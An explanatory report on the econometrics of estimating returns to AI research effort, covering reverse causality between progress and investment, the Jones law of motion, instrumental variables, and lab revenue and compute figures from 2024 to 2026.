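# Reverse causality between AI progress and research investment

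## What is being estimated, and why cause runs both ways

Reverse causality between AI progress and research investment is a measurement problem in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that develop AI pay for researchers and computer chips, which improve their systems. Better systems attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more researchers and chips. Estimates of how much progress a given amount of research produces have to rely on data that reflect both effects.

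These quantities have all changed fast, and at similar rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates. Staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given standard has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from bulk text. For the whole training process, estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10.

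Suppose that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both triple every year. Effort might produce the whole gain, in which case a hiring freeze would slow progress. Or efficiency might triple regardless of the number of researchers, and investors, impressed by the progress, might triple their funding in response. A hiring freeze would then have no effect on progress. The data would be the same in both cases. Hardly anyone would argue that effort has no effect at all, but many mixtures of the two cases would fit the same data, and they imply quite different forecasts.

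### Efficiency, effort and the law that links them

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, so A doubles when the computation needed halves. One yardstick is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

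Research input, written I, is the effort that goes into improving algorithms, and it is harder to measure. A count of researchers is the obvious choice, but laboratories also need experimental compute, which is computation spent on research trials rather than on the final training run of a released model. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put about 90 percent of its research and development (R&D) computation outside final training runs, so a headcount alone leaves out a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues would combine the inputs into one index and weight the growth of each by its share of spending, but the laboratories do not publish those shares. Analysts must also decide whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the example of computer chess, where an analyst could count the people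 who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count can grow far faster, because it starts from a lower base.

Most work on the subject links A and I through an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. He meant it for the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Economists call it the Jones law of motion:

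growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research. Lambda (λ) is the percentage rise in the growth rate of A when research input rises by one percent and A is held fixed. It falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot split a problem between them. Beta (β) measures how fast progress gets harder, as the percentage fall in the growth rate of A when A is one percent higher and research input is held fixed. A positive β means researchers found the easy improvements first. The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research effort.

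If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then r = 2. A laboratory that quadruples its research input doubles the growth rate of A, since the square root of 4 is 2. Progress then gets harder as A rises, and the growth rate is back to its original level by the time A reaches 16 times its starting value, so two doublings of input have produced four doublings of efficiency.

If A and I each grow at a constant percentage rate, the two forces must cancel exactly, and r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I. This makes r very easy to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use this method in a rough calibration where efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives an r of about 1. The estimate depends on the assumption that θ stays constant. If something other than research input was also raising A, and research input merely kept pace, the true r would be lower even though the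 two growth rates were the same.

Steady growth creates another problem, which would remain even if cause ran in only one direction. When A and I rise together at steady rates, any values of λ and β with the right ratio fit the data equally well, so the analyst can estimate r but not λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with American productivity and researcher numbers from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, which makes the 67 yearly observations about as informative as three for separating λ from β.

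The ratio r has drawn so much attention because it may determine whether progress speeds up or fades once AI systems do the research themselves. On a fixed stock of chips, research input would then rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A would vary as A^(λ−β). According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, progress fades if r is below 1, keeps its pace at exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two main outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three branches of AI research centre on values from 1.2 to 1.9, and for two of the three the 90 percent interval extends below 1. Because these values are so close to 1, even a moderate bias could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the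 other.

### The return path

The law of motion describes how effort produces progress, but it has no term for the effect of progress on effort. When a laboratory releases a model that can do something its predecessors could not, or do the same things at lower cost, customers pay for it, or investors conclude that they will. The laboratory's budget grows, so it hires researchers and orders chips. It can recruit within months, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. The extra people and machines allow the laboratory to run more experiments, some of which raise A.

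Cunningham and colleagues include this path in their model of AI development, with arrows from capabilities to economic output and from output to computing power. Output can stand for a whole economy's output or one AI company's revenue, and they think the company-level effect is obviously already happening. The companies describe themselves similarly. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar writes, "Revenue funds the next leap," and explains that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears. A company's account of its own strategy is weak evidence of how strong the effect is, but it makes it hard to argue that there is no effect.

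Revenue is only part of what funds the laboratories, and perhaps the smaller part. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current sales. Because investors pay for progress they expect, spending can rise a year or two before the advance that attracted it. The order of events therefore can't settle which caused the other, since the money will look like the cause even where the advance would have come anyway.

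AI progress can also add to research directly, without going through investors. Laboratories now use their own models for research, so a better model increases research input as soon as staff start using it, with no new hiring. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who measures research effort by headcount would miss this added input.

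### The vocabulary of cause and effect

The same problem arises with police and crime. Cities with more officers per resident may also have more burglaries, because city councils hire more police where crime is high. A simple comparison of cities therefore mixes the effect of police on crime with the effect of crime on police.

Economists call a supposed cause endogenous when it is related to unmeasured influences on the outcome, as the number of officers is here. If a factory closes, burglary may go up and the council may respond with more patrols, so an analyst who doesn't know about the closure sees police and crime rise together. Simultaneity bias is the error in an estimated effect that arises when the outcome, or whatever drives it, also moves the supposed cause. In this example, the bias can be large enough to make a protective effect of police look harmful.

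In AI research, the counterpart of the factory is a change in how easy progress is. The law of motion treats θ as a constant, but progress is easier in some years than in others. A new technique opens up a line of work, researchers notice, and money and people move in while the gains are still easy. The analyst has data on staff and efficiency, but not on how easy progress was at the time. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own chess estimates. They write that effort may depend on how promising the field looks at the time, so their result could be too high or too low depending on how people respond to that promise.

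One way to deal with reverse causality is to find a natural experiment, an event outside the analyst's control that changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a threat against foreign embassies leads a capital city to put 10 percent more officers on the streets for a month, and burglaries fall by 3 percent. Burglary did not prompt the extra patrols, so the analyst can infer that each additional percent of police cuts burglary by about 0.3 percent. In research, the event would have to change research input for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. For example, a laboratory might lose its funding because its main backer went bankrupt over property loans, rather than because its results were disappointing.

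The variable behind such a change, here the presence or absence of the alert, is called an instrument. It has to shift the supposed cause noticeably, which economists call relevance. It also has to satisfy the exclusion restriction, the assumption that it affects the outcome only through that cause. If the embassy threat also keeps residents at home in the evenings, burglars find fewer empty houses, and the 3 percent fall no longer measures the effect of the police alone. An analyst can check relevance in the data but has to defend the exclusion restriction mostly by argument.

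Whitfill and Wu (2025) make such an argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses data from AI laboratories to try to estimate how they shift between staff and computation when the relative price changes. Their instrument is the local wage for skilled labour, which is relevant because an AI company has to pay roughly what the local market pays. For the exclusion restriction, they argue that local wage trends are unlikely to alter a global AI firm's technology over a short period, except by changing the cost of labour. This is reasonable for most cities, but less so for a place like San Francisco, where the AI companies' own hiring may help to set the wage.

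Good instruments for the effect of research input on progress itself are scarce. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in their chess study, but found none that had enough data and an exclusion restriction that seemed much more believable than assuming that effort was unaffected by opportunity. They add that instruments usually make an estimate less biased but noisier, which is a real drawback when the data are already limited.

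### Reverse causality and common causes

Research effort and progress can also rise together because a third factor raises both. Cheaper chips are the leading candidate. When the price of computation falls, a laboratory with the same budget can run more experiments, and it may hire more people to design them. It can also train larger models, and the benefits of some algorithms appear only at large scale. Effort and measured efficiency then rise together, and cheaper chips account for part of the correlation. This makes chip prices a common cause, or confounder, which is different from reverse causality, where progress itself attracts investment.

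Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithmic ideas. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than existing estimates in a world where computation grows slowly or not at all. Those estimates come from years in which computation grew very quickly, and some of the gains that analysts credit to better algorithms may have depended on that growth. They give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute.

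The usual way of calculating A makes this worse. Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they generally take the growth in capabilities, subtract what the growth in training compute should explain, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. A single series for A hides that difference, and some of the progress it counts as the result of research would disappear if the models stopped growing.

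A common cause and reverse causality need different remedies. Better measurement can help a lot with a common cause. An analyst with good figures for experimental compute or chip prices can compare periods in which these were similar, or include them as separate inputs. This does not solve reverse causality, because investment depends partly on a sense among investors and researchers that progress is about to get easier, and no published series records that. The analyst needs some variation in research input that arose for reasons unrelated to actual or expected progress.

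Cunningham and colleagues offer a second reading of the result on scale, in which developers came up with algorithms suited to very large training runs because they expected computation to keep growing. They had little incentive to look for methods that work best with little computation. On that reading, the supply of chips affected which improvements researchers looked for as well as how much the improvements were worth. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find good algorithms of a kind that the historical record barely contains.

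## Evidence that investment follows capability gains

The investment response, φ (phi), is the percentage rise in research input that follows a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency. If φ is 0.5, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads laboratories to raise their research input by about 40 percent.

Growth rates give a quick but poor estimate of φ. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, A and research input grow equally fast, so dividing the growth rate of input by that of A gives a φ of 1. This ratio is just the reciprocal of r, so it adds no information. It also equals φ only if better algorithms were the only thing raising research input, and cheaper chips or easier credit would have raised it too.

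To measure this effect properly, an analyst would start from a jump in efficiency that investors had neither expected nor funded. The analyst would then compare the later budgets of laboratories that could use the new method with what those laboratories would otherwise have spent. Cunningham and colleagues define the closest published quantity, the extra budget that a given gain in capability brings a laboratory through sales or fundraising, but they do not estimate it. The available evidence is less direct and concerns sales, fundraising, and how companies divide their existing staff and chips.

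### Revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is Epoch AI's capability score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Tenfold growth over 15 points is 16.6 percent more revenue per point.

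Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A 1 percent rise in A would then add 0.065 points to the ECI, which is associated with about 1 percent more revenue. If laboratories spent a constant share of revenue on research, and the prices of staff and chips stayed constant, this would suggest a φ near 1.

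But the AI Futures Project's figure shows only that capability and revenue rose together, and nobody has measured how one responds to the other. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Fifteen points is therefore about a year of progress, and the figure is equivalent to revenue growing roughly tenfold a year. Anything else that grew steadily over the period, such as the number of sales staff, would track revenue just as closely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its method leaves out other influences, including the share of computation a company devotes to serving customers and its profit margin on that service. Revenue also funded some of the capability gains, so the relation partly reflects the effect of money on progress.

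The ratio depends heavily on the choice of company. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). At 14 ECI points a year, its revenue grew about 19 percent per point. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or growth of about 8 percent per point. In terms of A, these figures imply that each percent of efficiency came with about 1.1 percent more revenue at Anthropic and 0.5 percent more at OpenAI. The ratio also depends on the period. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third, although Epoch AI describes the rise in the best ECI score as linear.

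The latest figures also differ in reliability. Anthropic's revenue and commitments come from its stock-market filings, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's figures come only from press reports. Its $50 billion run rate comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not verify that article, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, but had its own source for $50 billion in September.

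| | Anthropic | OpenAI (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (October 31) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Commitments to about 2030, mostly for computing | $451.6 billion | about $750 billion |

In late September, Mills (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, but the later reports point to a much lower figure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026, in Russian).

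### Outside finance and anticipation

On these figures, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and earned $10 billion, with investors and lenders covering the difference. Anthropic nearly broke even, yet it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, about a year of sales at its October run rate. Shareholders were paying mainly for expected growth, and Cunningham and colleagues say the same of laboratory budgets generally.

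Much of φ therefore depends on how capability gains change a company's financing terms, such as the price at which it can sell shares or the interest rate on its debt. Cunningham and colleagues say they lack credible estimates of this effect.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), companies in the early 2020s trained models with commercial uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and these demonstrations attracted investment. The investment paid for larger supercomputers and so for more capable models, which attracted more users and more investment. This account is plausible, but the study measured the growth of supercomputers, not the effect of the demonstrations on investors.

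Data from Pilz and colleagues allow a rough comparison between companies and governments. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for publicly owned ones. This gap is what we would expect if revenue from better models led companies to invest more, since government laboratories have no customers to pay them for a better model. The evidence is weak because companies and governments differ in many other ways. The dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government systems much better than industry ones.

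Analysts often look for the direction of causation by checking which series moves first. A Granger test measures whether past values of one series help predict another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Anticipation can make this test give the wrong answer. Suppose early results in 2026 point to a large efficiency gain in 2028. Investors hear of them and double their funding in 2027, and the gain arrives in 2028, as it would have without the extra money. Past funding now predicts progress, while past progress does not predict funding. The test suggests that funding caused the progress and that φ is zero, when in fact the expected progress attracted the funding.

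Long contracts make it harder to tell whether investment or capability moved first, because a company may sign an order, receive the chips and pay for them in different years. Anthropic's filing shows $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, about half of which fall after 2030. A payment in 2032 may therefore reflect what the company expected in 2026. Analysts who date spending by signature could reach a different conclusion from those who date it by payment.

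An event study tries to get around this by comparing an outcome, often a share price, just before and just after an announcement. It measures only the effect of news that investors had not expected. If they already knew that a strong model was coming, they may have invested billions of dollars beforehand, and the share price may not have changed on the day of release.

OpenAI's releases in late 2026 provide an informal contrast of this kind. The Journal reported that sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, which its sources blamed largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. The run rate at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI also cut the size of its funding round and the valuation it was seeking. This fits a positive φ, but it compares only two releases, and much else was changing at the time. The Straits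 Times credits OpenAI's third-quarter growth to price cuts and AI agents as well as new models. The Financial Times had reported the smaller funding round by October 31, after several weeks of falling technology shares, so market conditions may explain the smaller round just as well as any model does.

Investors also revalue AI companies for reasons that have little to do with capability. *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed financial details. Higher borrowing costs had already made investors more cautious.

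### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American chip export controls, came close to providing the unexpected jump in efficiency needed to measure φ. Its V3 model matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, brought this efficiency gain to wide public attention. American laboratories could now learn from a gain that DeepSeek had funded.

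Many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips, since the companies could do the same work with less computation. In this report's terms, the commentators were predicting a negative φ for computing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently.

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, also expected spending on computation to rise, but thought the Jevons paradox was a poor argument for this. Most studies of modern energy markets find that extra demand offsets only part of the saving from greater efficiency. Better fuel economy in cars tends to reduce costs without raising total use much, but more efficient use of water has often increased consumption. There is therefore no general rule for whether greater efficiency in AI will increase total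 use of computation.

Barnett thinks that whether spending on AI rises when its price falls depends on how readily AI can replace other things people pay for, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the price of an AI service halves, spending rises by 50 percent when customers buy three times as much, but falls by 25 percent when they buy only one and a half times as much. Barnett expects a large increase in use because AI can substitute for human labour.

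He also describes a "performance effect", in which better algorithms raise the performance a laboratory can expect from a training run of a given size, making larger runs more attractive. He thought V3's main techniques would work even at unprecedented scales. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, mostly gives more people access to existing capabilities.

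Barnett's main evidence is that spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. This refutes the claim that efficiency gains must reduce total spending, but it does not establish the value of φ, because spending may have risen for other reasons and might have risen even faster without the efficiency gains.

Barnett's history of computing suggests that spending can either rise or fall as a technology improves. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. The share of economic output spent on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash even though computation kept getting cheaper. Barnett suggests that consumers may have had enough devices. He expects AI spending to level off in the same way if AI runs out of new uses, and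 to keep rising if AI can automate a large share of human work.

The fall in demand that the commentators predicted has not yet happened. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, nearly four times what it spent a year earlier. AI Central reports that Meta was planning capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's work raised or lowered these figures, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent without it. V3's efficiency may also have been less surprising than the publicity suggested. Barnett pointed out that it was not very unusual given how fast algorithms had been improving for years.

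### Staff and chips inside the companies

A laboratory can also respond to a better model by moving staff and chips it already has, without raising any money. In the clearest example, the share of OpenAI's research computation used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This growth is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on running models for research was probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

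If OpenAI took the chips from experiments, total research input rose only to the extent that the chips were more useful for coding than for experiments. The company presumably thought they were, but the 100-fold figure doesn't measure how much more useful.

Commercial success can temporarily reduce research input. Serving a popular model takes many chips, and a company that cannot get new ones quickly may have to take some from its researchers. Revenue then rises while research input falls, so an analyst who used revenue as a proxy for research budgets would get the sign of the short-run response wrong.

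Staff figures have a similar weakness. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a company's total headcount does not necessarily track its number of researchers. A laboratory that doubles its staff after a successful release may have hired mostly salespeople.

### More effort when progress slows

Companies sometimes put in more effort because progress is disappointing. A lab that has promised investors a better model by a certain date may assign more people and chips to the project if early results are poor, much as chip makers added researchers to keep up with Moore's law. Competition can have the same effect. The Journal says OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, and that after the weak reception of GPT-6.2 it was preparing new models for markets such as cybersecurity. The article gives no figures for research effort, so this example is only an illustration.

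This behaviour is compatible with a positive φ, which describes how research input responds to the level of efficiency already reached. The schedule concerns how easy further progress currently is. The response to opportunity, ψ (psi), measures how much research input responds to short-run changes in that ease that investors or researchers can see but the analyst cannot. It is positive if people and money move into a field when a new technique makes progress easier, and negative if companies make up for a difficult year by working harder.

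A disappointing year could push research investment up or down in the same laboratory. Investors may offer less money just as managers want to spend more to get back on schedule. Anthropic's share sale left it with plenty of money for such an effort. A company that depends on outside finance for half its costs, as OpenAI did in the third quarter, is less able to increase spending after a setback if its investors lose confidence.

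## How two-way causation biases an estimate, and in which direction

Whether people and money follow opportunity or move against it matters for any estimate of the returns to research. A model with two equations shows why. The progress equation is the Jones law of motion in logarithms:

log(growth rate of A) = constant − β log A + λ log I + u

A is the level of efficiency at the start of a year, while I and the growth rate are for the whole year. The term u is how easy progress is that year, apart from the added difficulty that comes with a higher A. It is positive when good ideas come easily and negative when they are hard to find.

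The investment equation describes what laboratories and their backers do:

log I = φ log A + ψu + z

Effort rises with the efficiency already reached (φ) and responds to how easy progress currently is (ψ). It also varies for unrelated reasons, which make up z. For example, z would fall if a laboratory's main backer went bankrupt over property loans.

Erdil and colleagues derive nearly the same progress equation as an approximation, which works if the observations are close together and A rises from each one to the next. The investment equation, error formulas and worked numbers below are this report's own unless the text credits a source.

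### The errors in λ and β

Suppose for now that u does not persist, so a good year does not help predict the next one. Past good years have helped build up A, but the current u has not, so u and log A are unrelated. Suppose also that z is unrelated to both.

An analyst has figures for A and I but not for u or z. The usual approach is a least-squares regression, which finds the values of λ and β that best fit the data. To separate the effect of I from the effect of A, the analyst needs variation in effort that A does not explain. In the investment equation, this variation is log I − φ log A, which equals ψu + z, so part of it is opportunity.

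The size of the error depends on how much higher u tends to be when this leftover effort is one unit higher. Call that amount δ (delta). Writing var for the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies around its average, the standard formula for a regression slope gives

δ = ψ var(u) / (ψ² var(u) + var(z))

The best guess of u from the available data is then δ × (log I − φ log A). Substituting this guess for u in the progress equation adds δ to the coefficient on log I and subtracts δφ from the coefficient on log A. The regression therefore gives λ + δ instead of λ, and β + δφ instead of β, however many years of data the analyst has.

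If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the true r is 0.8. If ψ is also 0.5 and both variances are 1, the bias δ is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so the estimated λ is 0.8, twice the true value. A laboratory that raised its effort by 10 percent would raise the growth rate of A by about 4 percent, but the analyst would predict about 8 percent, because half of the estimated effect comes from investors' good timing.

A variance of 1 is unrealistically large for u, but the variances affect δ only through their ratio. If the variance of z rose to 9, δ would fall to 0.05 and the estimated λ to 0.45. If z did not vary, δ would be 2 and the estimated λ would be 2.4. A stronger response to opportunity can increase or reduce the error. With equal variances, δ peaks at 0.5 when ψ is 1 and falls to 0.3 when ψ is 3, because a small change in opportunity then produces a large change in effort.

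The estimate of β is also biased, because the analyst mistakes the effect of poorer research opportunities for the effect of A. Suppose two years have the same research effort but different levels of A. If φ and ψ are positive, the higher A accounts for more of the effort in its year, so opportunity probably accounts for less. The year with the higher A therefore tends to have poorer opportunities, which slow its progress.

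### The error in r

Since λ and β are both too high when δ and φ are positive, their ratio may be too high or too low. The estimated r is

(λ + δ) / (β + δφ)

The estimate is a weighted average of the true r and 1/φ, with weights β and δφ, so it always lies between them. In the example, the true r is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.89 if φ is 1, 1.14 if φ is 0.5, and 0.62 if φ is 2. An r of 1.14 would mean that automated research speeds up on a fixed stock of chips, when it would actually fade. The estimate can also wrongly imply that research fades when it would speed up. If λ were 0.5, β 0.4, δ 0.4 and φ 2, the true r would be 1.25 but the estimate would be 0.75.

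Negative values of ψ are more troublesome. If laboratories work harder in difficult years, δ is negative and effort looks less productive than it is. With ψ = −0.5, δ is −0.4 and the estimated λ is exactly 0. An analyst would conclude that research effort has no effect, although doubling it would raise the growth rate by about a third. The table keeps λ at 0.4, β at 0.5 and both variances at 1, so the true r is always 0.8.

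| ψ | Estimated λ | Estimated r, φ = 0.5 | Estimated r, φ = 1 | Estimated r, φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 5.60 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When δ is negative, the estimate is no longer confined to the range between r and 1/φ. The value of 5.60 is large because it comes from dividing by the estimated β, which is only 0.03.

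A little algebra gives the direction of the error in general. The estimated r minus the true r equals

δ(1 − φr) / (β + δφ)

When the estimated β is positive, a positive δ makes the estimate of r too high if φr is below 1 and too low if φr is above 1. A negative δ reverses both results.

The product φr also determines whether growth would be steady if effort simply followed A, because the growth rate of A would then vary as A^(λφ−β), which is constant only if φr = 1. The error in r disappears at that value, even though the estimates of λ and β are both wrong. If φr were well above 1, progress would have accelerated noticeably, unless it was also becoming harder for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, which makes it somewhat less likely that a positive ψ has led analysts to underestimate r.

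The revenue figures discussed earlier are weak evidence that φ is near 1. If φ is exactly 1 and δ is positive, the estimated r lies between the true r and 1, so it is too close to 1 but on the correct side. The bias would then not affect forecasts that depend only on whether r exceeds 1. However, nobody has measured φ, and even the sign of ψ is uncertain. If cheaper chips push effort up while A is rising, the φ that matters for the error in r is the total rise in effort that accompanies a one percent rise in A, whatever its cause.

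### The same problem in farms and factories

Economists encountered this problem when they tried to estimate production functions, equations that link a firm's output to the labour, machinery and other inputs it uses. According to Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers, Marschak and Andrews (1944) first pointed out, in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, that a firm's productivity affects its choice of inputs. A more productive firm hires more workers, and an analyst who cannot observe productivity credits the workers with all of the extra output. Economists now call this error transmission bias. In the model of AI research, the growth rate of A corresponds to output and u corresponds to productivity.

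Theory gives some idea of how large ψ might be. Schrimpf (2025), in *Estimating Production Functions*, works out how many workers a profit-maximizing firm would hire. If one percent more labour yields 0.4 percent more output (an elasticity of 0.4), a one percent rise in expected productivity leads the firm to hire 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, percent more workers. A laboratory that valued each percentage point of growth equally, and weighed it against the cost of research, would behave the same way, so its ψ would be 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.4 and equal variances, δ would be 0.44 and the estimated λ would be 0.84.

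If z did not vary, δ would equal 1/ψ, which is 1 − λ for this laboratory, and the estimated λ would be exactly 1, whatever its true value. Hoch (1958), in *Simultaneous Equation Bias in the Context of the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, found a more general version of this result. In one of the two models Hoch examined, the estimated elasticities of all the inputs tended to add up to about one, regardless of their true values. An analyst of AI research who estimated λ to be close to 1 might conclude that researchers hardly ever duplicate one another's work, when the estimate reflected laboratories' skill at choosing when to spend.

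The direction of the bias is clearer for ordinary firms than for AI laboratories. *Lecture Notes* (2017) on production functions says economists would generally expect the coefficients on inputs to be too high. This follows if firms expand when they are unusually productive, but AI laboratories may also expand when research goes badly.

Entering staff and chips as separate inputs can also bias their coefficients in opposite directions. The textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* explains that the coefficient on an input firms can change quickly, such as labour, is too high, while the coefficient on slow-moving capital is typically too low. The labour coefficient picks up some of the variation that both inputs share. Laboratories can add staff much faster than they can add data centres, so the estimates would probably overstate the productivity of staff and understate that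 of chips. These biases could be reversed, however, because a company can quickly move chips it already owns from serving customers to research.

Poor measurement of research effort adds a separate error, which tends to reduce the estimated λ. Suppose the analyst measures effort by total headcount, which adds random noise with a variance of 1 to log I. In the example with ψ = 0.5, the estimated λ falls from 0.8 to 0.44. This is nearly right only because two large errors happen to offset each other. Better staff records would move the estimate further from the truth unless the analyst also dealt with the response to opportunity.

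Attempts to avoid transmission bias can make measurement error worse. A common method compares each firm only with its own past, which removes permanent differences in productivity but also discards much of the real variation in inputs. In *Production Functions*, Griliches and Mairesse (1995) concluded that researchers trying to avoid simultaneity had used ever thinner slices of data, which made other problems worse.

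### What an instrument recovers

An instrumental-variable estimate uses only the variation in effort that comes from the instrument, z. On average, u is no higher when z is high. So if z raises effort by 10 percent, the growth rate of A rises by about 4 percent, which is the true effect when λ is 0.4.

The general formula, from the textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables*, divides the instrument's covariance with the outcome by its covariance with the input. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. In the progress equation, the covariance of z with the log growth rate is λ var(z), because z is unrelated to both u and A. Its covariance with log I is var(z). Dividing the first by the second gives λ, whatever the value of ψ, even when ψ is −0.5 and an ordinary regression would give a λ of zero. The analyst can then subtract λ log I from the log growth rate and regress the remainder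 on log A to find β.

Nobody observes z itself, so the analyst needs an instrument, meaning a measured event or price that accounts for some of z. If the instrument has little effect on effort, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the estimate is unstable. If λ differs between laboratories, the estimate applies only to those whose effort the instrument changed. For example, we would learn little about λ at OpenAI from a shock that forced small start-ups to lay off researchers.

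Input prices are the traditional instruments for production functions. They are valid only if they are unrelated to productivity, and Schrimpf warns that price changes over time may reflect changes in average productivity. Chip prices could easily have this problem. When a new technique makes progress easier across the field, every laboratory wants more chips and the price rises, so high prices coincide with good years for research. If high prices also lead laboratories to buy fewer chips, the easier progress would offset some of the effect of having fewer chips, and the estimate would understate how useful chips are.

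### Level, opportunity and persistence

The bias from reverse causality depends on what research effort responds to. Suppose laboratories spend more when A is higher but take no account of how easy progress currently is, so ψ is zero. Then δ is also zero, and a regression that includes log A gives the correct λ and β in a long enough record. If the regression left out log A and nearly all the variation in effort came from A, it would estimate λ − β/φ instead of λ. With φ = 1 in the running example, this is −0.1, so more research would appear to slow progress.

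Including log A does not help much if effort varies little for other reasons. With ψ at zero, the standard error of the estimated λ (its typical sampling error) is roughly the square root of var(u)/(n × var(z)), where n is the number of years. With 25 years of data and both variances at 1, the standard error is 0.2, which is tolerable for a λ of 0.4. If the standard deviation of z is only 0.1, the standard error rises to 2, which makes the estimate useless, and bringing it back to 0.2 would take 2,500 years of data. Erdil and colleagues illustrated this collinearity problem with American productivity data.

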